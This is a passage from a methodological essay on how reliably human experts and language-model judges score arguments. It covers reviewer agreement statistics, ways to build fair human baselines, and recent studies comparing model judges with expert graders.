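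The panels could end up further apart on an application after discussing it. On a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), three panels' reviewers initially gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3. After discussion, the full panels' averages were 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0.

Pier and colleagues suggest that each panel worked out its own understanding of the scale. In the recordings, they found 71 moments when someone justified a score or challenged another person's. In one of these, which gave the paper its title, a panel member told a reviewer that his comments were harsher than his score.

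Discussion may not have driven the panels apart, though. The initial figure of 0.23 covers all the applications, while the later ones can only cover those that at least two panels discussed. Applications needed good initial scores to be discussed, so these started with similar scores and had more room to diverge. Among discussed applications, agreement between individual reviewers was already slightly negative before anyone met.

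Discussion still shows no sign of bringing panels closer together. Pier and colleagues also describe a Finnish experiment (Fogelholm and colleagues, 2012) in which two randomly assigned panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion didn't improve reliability. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, discussion barely changed the correlation between committees.

All the raters of the 52 critiques discussed them with each other, so their close final scores show agreement within one group, like the 0.67 within the NIH panels. Nobody has checked whether a second group, discussing the same critiques separately, would reach similar scores.

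### Adding more graders

Averaging the scores of several graders is the surest way to raise reliability, and it works even if nobody improves the rubric. Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of graders (k) needed for a target reliability (R) when a single grader's reliability is r:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

| Reliability of one grader | Comparable setting | Reliability of three graders' average | Graders needed for 0.80 | Graders needed for 0.90 |
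|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Australian social science and humanities proposals | 0.44 | 16 | 34 |
| 0.34 | Journal manuscripts | 0.61 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.50 | *BMJ* editors rating reviews (approximate) | 0.75 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.60 | Student essays | 0.82 | 3 | 6 |

If a better rubric raised the reliability of a single grader from 0.34 to 0.60, reaching a combined reliability of 0.80 would take three graders instead of eight.

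Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, use similar mathematics to argue that many readers reviewing openly would judge papers better than two or three referees chosen by a journal. They start from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem that if voters are right more often than not, and their votes are independent, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. For example, if each grader has a 70% chance of correctly passing or failing an argument, the majority of three graders is right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84% of the time.

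Their second theorem is that if each reviewer's error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of n reviewers' scores has an error variance of σ²/n. The average of four graders' scores therefore has half the typical error of one grader's score.

The third theorem allows reviewers to value different things. One might care too much about simplicity and another too little. If these biases don't lean in one direction overall, they tend to cancel out as the number of reviewers grows. In ethics, one grader might be too generous to arguments about consequences and another to arguments about rights, and their average could be fairer than either score.

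All three theorems assume a rough common standard of quality. Arvan and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that peer review would make little sense as quality control without one. But they mean the research community's own standard, so the theorems can't show that the community is right.

The theorems also require independent errors. Arvan and colleagues acknowledge that when votes are correlated, a jury can in the worst case be less accurate than its individual members. A milder form of this problem is easy to miss because the Spearman–Brown formula counts anything graders have in common, including shared errors, as quality.

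Suppose a single grader's reliability is 0.50, with 0.35 coming from the quality of the arguments and 0.15 from graders' shared taste for confident prose. Adding graders brings the panel's reliability closer to 1, but the correlation between its average score and true quality never rises above 0.84.

Choosing graders with different moral theories and training should reduce this kind of shared error. It would probably also make any two of them agree less, so a diverse panel could look less reliable than a panel of like-minded colleagues while giving more accurate average scores.

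### A plausible range

A single-grader reliability of about 0.4 to 0.6 seems achievable for philosophers scoring the overall quality of moral arguments. The lower end is close to the best that reviewers usually manage on rigour, and it matches how well the health sciences judges agreed on whether an article's data supported its conclusions. The upper end matches the reliability of essay marking, and the *BMJ* editors' agreement was around the middle. The raters in Cooper and colleagues' dataset may have done a little better than 0.6, but they had written the rubric and knew each other's thinking.

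This range is for graders who work alone, have practised using a rubric that explains each score, and grade a batch that includes both poor and excellent arguments. If the variance in quality were half as large, the same graders would reach only about 0.25 to 0.43. Narrower questions could produce higher agreement. For example, experts checking whether responses met *MoReBench*'s criteria reached a kappa of 0.75, but someone still has to decide whether meeting those criteria amounts to good moral reasoning.

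If a single grader's reliability is 0.4, a panel needs six graders to reach a reliability of 0.80. If it is 0.6, three are enough. Cooper and colleagues' raters took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short text. At ten minutes per rating, scoring 1,000 arguments with panels of three to six graders would take 500 to 1,000 hours of expert time.

A direct test would cost far less. Two groups of philosophers, unconnected to each other or to the people who wrote the rubric, could score the same 100 arguments, with each member working alone, then score them again some months later. Comparing the groups would show whether agreement extends beyond one circle of colleagues, and the repeat scores would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from graders' own inconsistency.

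## How should a model judge be compared with graders who disagree?

If two philosophers' scores for the same arguments correlate at only 0.34, it can seem unreasonable to expect a model judge to agree with either of them more closely. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. In their study, people worked with a chatbot to produce images, job-application messages and funny acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results. Three human raters who scored a sample of the same work as a check on GPT-5 didn't agree well with one another. Morabito and colleagues call human agreement "the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on rubrics this subjective".

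Agreement between two human graders does not set a mathematical limit on how closely a model judge can agree with one of them. When two people score the same text, both scores contain errors. A very accurate judge's score contains little error, so it should match one person's score better than another person's score would.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim that agreement between annotators limits a model's performance in journal articles, university lectures and a well-known textbook's slides. A 2017 paper had already listed 20 systems that beat this supposed ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui simulated two people sorting items into two classes, each more likely to say "yes" the higher an item's underlying value. The two people had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, but a simple statistical model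 trained on their labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with them, because it always chose the more likely label while they sometimes chose the other.

### The real limit

Suppose each grader's score is the argument's quality plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to quality and to each other. The correlation between two graders is then the product of their correlations with quality, so if two equally accurate graders correlate at r, each correlates with quality at √r. The same rule applies to a judge whose errors are unrelated to the grader's:

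judge's correlation with one grader = judge's correlation with quality × √r

If r is the correlation between two reviewers' scores, a model judge's correlation with a single reviewer's scores has a limit of √r, which a judge that correlated perfectly with quality would reach. For journal reviewers, r averages 0.34, so the limit is 0.58.

A judge that correlates at 0.34 with a grader is therefore as accurate as one typical grader, and well short of perfect. A judge that correlates at 0.80 with quality would correlate at about 0.47 with a grader. The last column of this table gives the reliability of a three-person average, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

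| | Correlation with quality | Correlation with one grader | Correlation with the average of three graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another typical human grader | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| A better judge | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| A perfect judge | 1 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

If philosophers with a good rubric reached a single-grader reliability of 0.4 to 0.6, a perfect judge's grades would correlate with one philosopher's grades at 0.63 to 0.77.

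Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the same two reference points for essay marking, one for a perfect scorer and one for a scorer with as much error as a single human. In the simulation with the noisiest raters, weighted kappa was 0.48 between two raters and 0.80 between the true scores and the raters' average.

Percent agreement works in a similar way. In *TripScore* (2025), which evaluates AI travel planning, pairs of people agreed on 71.7% of three-way labels. If each wrong label is equally likely, each person was right about 83.9% of the time, so a model that was always right would agree with a person that often. The model tested agreed with people 60.3% of the time, which implies it was right about 69% of the time.

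Some arguments may also be harder to score consistently than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates how well a perfect judge would correlate with the ratings when their noise varies from item to item. The square of this estimate predicts how well the ratings would correlate with a fresh set, so researchers can check the estimate by collecting a second set of ratings.

### What the limit assumes

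"Quality" in these formulas means the average score that an unlimited number of similar graders would give. If a Kantian and a consequentialist score an argument differently for equally defensible reasons, the formulas count both departures from the average as error. A "perfect" judge therefore reproduces the average opinion, which may not be the best one.

Different panels of graders may also produce different averages for a judge to match. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a model judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 on average with those of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't rating at random. But the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers'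 ratings no better than the judge did.

Both panels' average ratings were reliable, at roughly 0.8 or above on most criteria, so by the formula, a perfect judge's correlation with either panel would be about 0.9, but no judge could come close to that with both. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and couldn't identify why the panels differed. The experts saw each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones, so their errors probably weren't independent.

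A judge that shares the graders' errors can look better than a perfect judge because it agrees with the graders more. Suppose graders correlate at 0.34, of which 0.24 comes from the quality of the arguments and 0.10 from a shared taste for confident prose. A judge that tracked only quality, and did so perfectly, would correlate with a grader at √0.24, or 0.49. A judge that also rewarded confident prose as much as the graders do, and made no other errors, would correlate at √0.34, or 0.58. Language models could easily acquire this kind of bias because they learn from human writing and often from human ratings.

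### When the judge gets an easier comparison

Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their errors, so almost anyone agrees better with an average than with one person. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment*, a 2026 study of spoken-language tests with 80 trained raters, gives an extreme example. Two raters' fluency scores correlated at about 0.39, but one rater's scores correlated at 0.62 with the consensus of all 80. A program whose scores correlated at 0.55 with the consensus would exceed the 0.39 between two raters and still be less accurate than a typical rater.

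Morabito and colleagues make this mistake when they conclude that GPT-5 agreed with their raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. They compare the average correlation between two raters (0.30 across the three tasks) with GPT-5's correlation with the average of all three raters (also 0.30). It would be fairer to compare GPT-5's correlation with a typical rater's correlation with the average of three others. This table gives estimates of that figure and of the correlation a perfect judge would have, using the formulas above.

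| Task | Two raters | Typical rater with the average of three others | GPT-5 with the average of three raters | Perfect judge with the average of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Messages | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

GPT-5 was probably at least as good as a typical rater on images and worse on the other two tasks. But with 54 submissions per task, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2.

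In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot replies to distressed Reddit users. Two clinically trained annotators rated how far each reply endorsed the user's view of events. The annotators agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only 0.40, while two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the annotators' average. Chi and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the judges outperformed the humans, because averaging removes some of each person's quirks.

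Averaging probably explains only part of that gap. If the kappas behave like reliabilities, a third annotator would reach about 0.48 against the average of the first two, well below the judges. But the annotators rated just 60 replies, and the 95% confidence interval for their kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true kappa were at the top of that interval, a third annotator would reach about 0.71, above both judges.

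On another scale, which measured how far replies offered a new perspective, averaging could explain the whole lead. One judge's correlation with the annotators' average was 0.71, slightly above the 0.69 between individual annotators, but a third annotator compared with that same average would have reached about 0.75.

Researchers can also favour humans in the comparison by including a person's own score in the average that person is compared with. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates an upper bound for models from how well one person's responses match everyone's combined responses, which seem to include that person's. With three graders and a reliability of 0.34, a grader's correlation with the average of the other two would be about 0.42. Including the grader's own score would raise it to 0.75.

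### A matched human baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, solve this by holding out one human rater at a time and comparing that person's scores with the median of the others'. They reanalysed three datasets of human ratings, which covered code summaries, code readability, and programmers' notes about what they changed and why. For each dataset, they used the model judge that the original researchers had found to be best. The figures here are Krippendorff's alpha.

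| What was rated | Judge with the human median | Humans with each other | Held-out human with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Notes: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The most disputed half of the "why" ratings | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judges appear to beat humans in the last three rows when the usual baseline is used. With the matched baseline, they lead only on the disputed notes, and that lead is not statistically significant. The judges trailed the matched baseline in all nine whole-dataset comparisons, though the gap was only 0.03 on the "why" ratings and was not significant on readability. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

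The comparison isn't exact, because the judge is scored against the median of all six raters of the notes, while the held-out human is scored against the median of the other five. When He and colleagues scored both against the same five raters, and also used those five to determine which notes were disputed, the human scored slightly better than the judge on the disputed "why" ratings.

A matched baseline doesn't always favour humans. On readability, CodeVisionary, which combines the scores of several AI agents, had an alpha of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for a held-out human. Its lead became statistically significant in the stricter check.

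### Disputed arguments

Someone grading moral arguments may want to know how a judge does on the ones that divide experts. But picking arguments because the graders disagreed guarantees that those graders will look bad on them. Some of their disagreement was due to chance, and the judge's scores played no part in the selection, so the comparison favors the judge.

He and colleagues found that this can create a large false lead. On code summaries that all three raters scored differently for content, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched baseline by 0.43. They then put a human in the judge's place and picked the disputed summaries using the disagreement between the other two raters. The human led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

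With six or more graders, one group of three can identify the disputed arguments and another group can provide the human baseline. When He and colleagues did this for the "why" ratings, GPT-4 and the humans performed almost equally well.

They also propose a single score, on which 0 means scoring at random and 1 means agreeing with individual humans as well as humans agree with each other. Items that humans dispute get less weight, so the most disputed half of the "why" ratings contributes only 17% of the total. For moral arguments, a score like this would mostly measure performance on the easy cases.

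### The alternative annotator test

A researcher who wants to replace human graders with a model needs a decision rule as well as an agreement coefficient. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose such a rule in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It tests whether the model represents a group of people better than one of the group's members does. The test requires at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items that they have all scored.

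The test holds out one person at a time. Suppose the held-out philosopher gives an argument 9 out of 10, the model gives it 6, and the other two philosophers give it 6 and 7. The model is closer to the other two, so it wins on that argument. A tie counts as a win for both sides. The researcher repeats this for every argument and tests whether the model's share of wins is high enough compared with the held-out philosopher's. The model passes overall if it succeeds against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

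"High enough" includes an allowance for the cost of human labour, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 20 percentage points when the model would replace experts and 10 when it would replace crowdworkers. A model could therefore replace philosophers even if they won somewhat more often than it did. The allowance makes sense for saving money, but a model that passes may still be worse than an expert.

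Calderon and colleagues tested six models, now long out of date, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

The test can be too strict when people disagree a lot. If the two remaining philosophers give 3 and 9, it is partly luck whether the model's score or the excluded philosopher's is closer to theirs, so even a good judge may fail. Calderon and colleagues see some value in this, since a failure could alert researchers to unclear instructions or unsuitable graders.

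A judge that barely distinguishes good work from bad can also do well on measures of closeness. On the expert ratings of news summaries that Narayanan also used, a small Mistral model's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Yet it did at least as well as a held-out expert 62% of the time, the highest share of the six models tested. GPT-4o's share was 48%, although its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to lopsided ratings, which favour a judge that gives everything a typical mark. None of the six models passed on this dataset without example ratings in the prompt, but choosing between them by this share would have favoured the wrong one.

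Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a successor that doesn't need the same people to score every item. It repeatedly draws a few human scores for each item, swaps one for the model's, and checks how far the panel's agreement falls. By default, disagreement (1 minus the agreement coefficient) may rise by at most 10%. If three philosophers had an agreement of 0.34, the panel with the model would need at least 0.27.

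Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. With lower agreement, a dummy that gives every argument the average score could pass. Replacing one of three graders with this dummy halves Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 0.34 falls to 0.17, and the dummy fails. An alpha of 0.15 falls to 0.075, which is above the 0.065 that the 10% rule requires, so the dummy would pass with enough arguments. If graders agreed no better than many grant reviewers do, their agreement would be only slightly above the recommended minimum.

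A model can also pass the test while disagreeing with a minority of the graders. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of graders when this disagreement matters. For moral arguments, each group could consist of philosophers who favour the same moral theory.

### What a fair report should contain

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) comes close to a fair comparison. Four people and a model judge scored 168 images against reference explanations. The judge's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, above the average kappa between two people. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four people, while each person's correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. Averaging four people instead of three favored the judge, but by the formulas above, its correlation with a three-person average would still have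 been about 0.68. However, the sample covered the judge's own range of scores evenly, which tends to raise the judge's correlations more than the humans'.

A report on a model judge for moral arguments should include:

- each grader's scores from before any discussion, so that others can recalculate the results
- the graders' training and moral theories, with separate results for any large groups
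- agreement between pairs of graders and between the judge and each grader, using the same coefficient
- the judge's and a held-out grader's agreement with the average of the same other graders
- the highest agreement a perfect judge could expect, with the assumptions behind it
- pass rates or average scores, since a correlation hides differences in severity
- results for disputed arguments, identified by graders whose scores aren't part of the comparison
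- a margin of error for the gap between the judge and the humans

The margin of error matters a great deal when graders disagree. With 100 arguments and a single-grader reliability of 0.34, the expected correlation with one grader is 0.47 for the judge from the first table, which correlates at 0.80 with quality, and 0.34 for another human. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.15 to 0.17, so a study could easily miss the difference. With the average of six graders, the expected correlations are 0.70 for the judge and 0.51 for another human, which are further apart and have smaller margins of error.

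## How close do model judges come to human experts?

Model judges agree with an expert about as well as another expert does when the question is narrow, such as whether a legal answer mentions a particular rule. When they judge how good a piece of work is, their results range from roughly as good as one human reviewer's to barely better than guessing. Hardly any of this evidence comes from moral arguments.

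### Finding planted errors

Model judges are easiest to assess when the right answers are already known. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave the preprints to 12 AI reviewing systems. One error changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140 in an abstract, although the paper later listed 14. A subtler one changed a ratio from 0.34 to 0.35.

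The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Results depended heavily on the model. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. No human reviewers took the test, so we don't know how many of these errors they would have caught.

The systems were also better at spotting some trivial errors than some serious ones. Excluding two systems that caught almost nothing, they caught 71% of cosmetic slips, such as typos, in the machine learning papers, but only 45% of errors such as a method that didn't match the results or a mention of evidence that the paper never presented. The second kind of error matters much more when grading a moral argument.

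Three models then acted as judges and voted on whether each review had caught each error. Any two judges' votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. As a check, one of the researchers made 132 of these decisions for one paper without seeing the judges' votes. The researcher agreed with the majority on 96% of them, with a kappa of 0.91. In all five disagreements, the majority credited the review with catching the error and the researcher did not.

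A separate panel of three models had the harder job of deciding, without an answer key, whether the AI reviewers' criticisms of clean copies of the papers were sound. Any two judges' votes correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58. Weaker judges can't explain the drop in agreement, because two of the three models were on both panels and the third was a stronger model from the same company.

The low agreement may be partly due to how rarely the panel rejected a criticism. It rejected only about 3% of the leading systems' general criticisms as false, and agreement coefficients tend to fall when nearly every verdict is the same. But Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real ambiguity about whether a point is a minor flaw or no flaw at all. They didn't check this panel against a human, so it's unclear which models were right when they disagreed.

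If a philosopher has already listed the flaws in a moral argument, the judge only has to check whether a critique mentions them. But if the critique raises an objection that isn't on the list, the judge has to decide whether that objection succeeds.

### Checking answers against a rubric

In law and finance, some model judges have matched experts at applying a rubric. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions and more than 19,000 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question that most readers should answer the same way, such as whether a response discusses a particular section of the US tax code.

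For 101 of the questions, two experts and three models independently graded answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Grader | Average kappa with an expert | Average macro F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Macro F1 measures how well a grader's "met" and "not met" verdicts match an expert's, giving both kinds equal weight. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1, so overall they do about as well as the experts.

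The comparison is fair because it compares every grader with one expert at a time rather than with an average. But doing only as well as a fallible expert is a modest result. If kappa behaves like a correlation here, a judge that made no mistakes would reach a kappa of about 0.77 with each expert.

These were small or ageing models even in 2025, so a current model may well do better. The two experts reached only 0.59 themselves, even on criteria designed to be objective. A criterion such as whether a moral argument "considers the interests of everyone affected" leaves more room for interpretation than one about a section of the tax code.

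### Scoring conference papers

On one measure, a model has beaten human reviewers at scoring whole papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, had models review 504 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR for 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. They held out one human reviewer at a time and measured how close that person's score was to the average of the paper's other reviewers. They then did the same for each model, using this formula with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

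closeness = 1 − |score − average of the other human reviewers|

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, compared with 0.835 for the held-out humans, 0.811 for GPT-5.5 and 0.791 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a ten-point scale, the typical human was off by about 1.6 points and Claude by about 1.2.

Holding out a human reviewer is the right way to set the baseline. But as with other measures of closeness, a judge can do well by keeping its scores near the middle, even if it can't tell good papers from bad.

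This alone could account for Claude's lead over the humans. At ICLR 2025, two reviewers' scores correlated at 0.15 before discussion and 0.33 after it. If agreement in 2026 was between those values and each paper had four reviewers, a dummy that gave every paper the average score would have a closeness of roughly 0.87 to 0.90. Claude's closeness of 0.882 is within that range, and the other two models did worse than the dummy would.

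Claude's scores did help distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, though. Given one of each, it scored the accepted paper higher 71% of the time, counting ties as half. On the same assumptions, and if the conference accepted the papers with the highest average scores, a new human reviewer would do so about 62% to 72% of the time. So Claude was probably about as good as one typical reviewer at predicting the decision, which is a more believable result than beating humans by five points of closeness.

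Part of the difference between the models is severity. GPT-5.5's average score was 3.55, more than a point below Claude's 4.68. Noise also contributes. Across ten reviews of the same paper, Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for the other two models. Averaging several of Gemini's reviews would remove much of this noise, but not a consistent bias.

### The effect of confident writing

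Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a bias toward confident writing in their main experiment. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in a confident style and in a hedged one, with instructions to leave the scientific content alone. All six models they tested preferred the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model closest to the human scores, had the strongest preference, scoring the confident version higher on 40% of papers and the hedged version higher on 6%. With the pass mark at 4.5, 21% of the papers passed only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one.

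The bias looks more like a penalty for hedging than a reward for confidence. Sonnet gave the original papers slightly higher scores than the confident rewrites. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested, while adding words like "clearly" to the hedged versions didn't raise them.

The hedged versions were extreme, with about 14 hedges per 1,000 words against 1.5 in the originals. A heavily hedged claim is also arguably a weaker claim, even if the data behind it are the same. Still, the result is worrying for ethics, where careful writers often have good reason to hedge. A model judge might mark down an argument for admitting that a moral intuition is contestable, when a philosopher might consider that admission a strength.

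No human reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so we don't know whether they share the judge's preference. If they do, that would make a biased judge's scores look closer to theirs.

### Good papers and the best papers

Models seem to be worse at identifying the best papers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) covers 300 ICLR 2026 papers on similar topics. The conference had chosen a third of them for talks, accepted a third as posters and rejected the rest. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each paper once.

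All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The researchers say they compared 200 accepted papers with 100 rejected ones, but their test statistics and p-values fit a comparison of 100 with 50. If the smaller numbers are correct, GPT-5.4 scored an accepted paper above a rejected one 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, again counting ties as half. The average human rating was higher for the accepted paper 92% of the time.

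That 92% isn't a fair baseline. It comes from averaging several people's ratings, while each model wrote only one review. More importantly, the conference had used those same ratings to decide which papers to accept.

The same problem affects the finding about the best papers. Human ratings clearly separated talks (a median of 6.5) from posters (5.33), while none of the models' ratings did. But the human ratings had helped determine which papers became talks. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 barely agreed on which papers deserved talks, so a second group of experts might not have clearly separated talks from posters either.

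The evidence that the models differ in severity is stronger. Gemini gave the typical rejected paper a 6, which on ICLR's scale means marginally above the acceptance threshold, while GPT-5.4 and Claude gave it a 4. Replacing one model with another could change which papers pass even if both rank the papers similarly.

The models' reviews also criticised papers more often for comparing their method with too few alternatives, while people's reviews more often criticised computing costs. Human reviewers of the same paper rarely raise the same points either, but the difference between models and people is systematic, so adding more reviews from the same models wouldn't remove it.

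### Choosing the better research idea

Models did much worse than people at judging proposed research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. On 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time.

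A judge that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and Fable 5's score was right at the edge of that range. Even with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, its score falls short of the estimate for humans.

The human figure of 77% may be somewhat high, because the researchers who supplied the preferences discussed their disagreements before giving their final scores. At the US National Institutes of Health, discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel but not between panels. A researcher who hadn't joined these discussions might therefore match the final preferences less often.

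The benchmark also includes only preferences that the researchers held strongly. This should raise human agreement, but should also make the pairs easier for models, so close calls are unlikely to explain the models' poor results.

A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection, that both the people and Fable 5 might do better with more time. The commenter estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 appeared to do little reasoning and had no web search. This objection would matter less for short moral arguments, which take less time to absorb than research proposals.

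### Models agree with each other more than with experts

Two studies suggest that several model judges may agree only because they share the same preferences, not because they are right.

In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 people who had written AI papers compared literature reviews, which summarise the research on a topic. Each person saw two anonymous drafts and chose the better one on five criteria. AI systems wrote some of the drafts and people wrote the others. A model judge, Qwen3-235B, then compared 500 of the same pairs. The researchers also compared Qwen3-235B's choices with those of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to see whether models agree with each other.

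| Criterion | Two experts agreed | Model and expert agreed | Two models agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 59% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 55% | 75% |
| Structure | 64% | 60% | 75% |
| Suggestions for research | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 61% | 75% |

On every criterion, the two models agreed with each other more than Qwen agreed with the experts. On overall usefulness, the difference between 86% and 61% suggests that the model judge fell well short.

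The models do less badly in the middle rows. Zhao and colleagues write that experts agreed more than the models did on structure and research suggestions, but their table shows the opposite. On research suggestions, for example, the model agreed with an expert more often than another expert did.

All the figures for experts are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that they come from only about 36 comparisons. If so, each has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. The scoring also pulled the model's accuracy down towards 50%, because the model had to pick a winner every time and got half credit whenever the expert called a tie or disliked both drafts.

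The experts and the model judge disagreed mostly about the human-written drafts, which the experts' votes put first out of ten and the judge put eighth. The rank correlation between the two lists, calculated from the published ratings for overall usefulness, is 0.64 (Zhao and colleagues report 0.47). Without the human drafts, it is 0.97, which means the judge ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts did.

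A model judge could rank ten AI systems almost perfectly and still wrongly conclude that all of them outperform philosophers. This error matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI systems reason about ethics as well as philosophers do.

Examples of expert judgment seem to bring model judges closer to experts. When Zhao and colleagues gave the judge past expert votes on similar drafts, along with research suggestions taken from human-written reviews, its reported correlation with the experts' ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Some of that gain may have come from teaching the judge to rate human drafts higher, but random examples helped less, so the choice of examples mattered.

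### Replies to hate speech

The other study that found models agreeing with each other, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026), covers a topic closer to ethics. It tested 12 models on replies that argue against hateful messages. Experts had scored each reply for relevance, aggressiveness, coherence (here, whether it makes specific arguments that counter the message), and whether someone could post it without editing.

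When the models chose the more coherent of two replies to the same message, the two that agreed most had a kappa of 0.76 with each other, but neither had a kappa above about 0.21 with the experts. Across all four qualities, one of the better models had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts.

Part of this gap comes from how Alali and colleagues built the comparison. The experts scored each reply separately, and the researchers inferred a preference from the two scores, counting equal scores as a tie. Nearly all the coherence scores were 1 or 2 out of 5, so half of the 450 pairs were ties. A model that never declared a tie would have a kappa of only 0.34, even if it picked the right winner in every pair that wasn't tied. Two models that both avoided ties could easily have a much higher kappa with each other.

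Consistent with this explanation, Qwen 2.5 72B's kappa with the experts rose from 0.25 to 0.35 when the model scored each reply separately and the researchers converted its scores into preferences in the same way. Models scoring single replies also didn't consistently agree with each other more than with the experts. One reason is that four of the 12 models gave nearly every reply the lowest score.

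This study used only open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind the best current ones. Its finding that models share tastes that experts don't is therefore plausible but not firmly established for the models people would use as judges today. If it holds for them, a panel of several models is less independent than it looks, and their agreement shouldn't count for much unless it is checked against human judgments.

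### How much of this concerns moral arguments?

None of these seven studies asked experts to grade moral arguments. The counterspeech study comes closest, since replies to hate speech often make moral claims. But its experts specialised in hate speech, and coherence was only one of the four qualities they scored. Fitness to post was the quality that depended most on overall judgment, and no model did clearly better than guessing at it, whether scoring single replies or comparing two replies to the same message.

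Two of the projects described earlier had experts grade philosophical or moral reasoning. In *MoReBench*, two experts checked whether AI responses met criteria for moral reasoning and agreed with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for experts in law and finance. So experts can agree on a moral subject when they are checking whether a response includes something specific. Their higher agreement also means that a model has to agree with them more closely to match a human expert. A model with a kappa of 0.60 in each field would match a second expert in law and finance but fall short of one in ethics.

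The other is the dataset of rated conceptual arguments, where GPT-5's scores were further from the main rater's than any other human rater's were. Only some of those arguments were about ethics, and GPT-5 is more than a year old.

In these results, as in the rest, models come closest to experts when someone has already decided what to look for, and do worse when they have to judge an argument's strength themselves. A current model could probably check a moral argument against a philosopher's list of criteria about as well as a second philosopher could. There is much less reason to trust its overall score, especially when it compares a philosopher's argument with one written by an AI system.

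## Should model judges be held to a higher standard than human reviewers?

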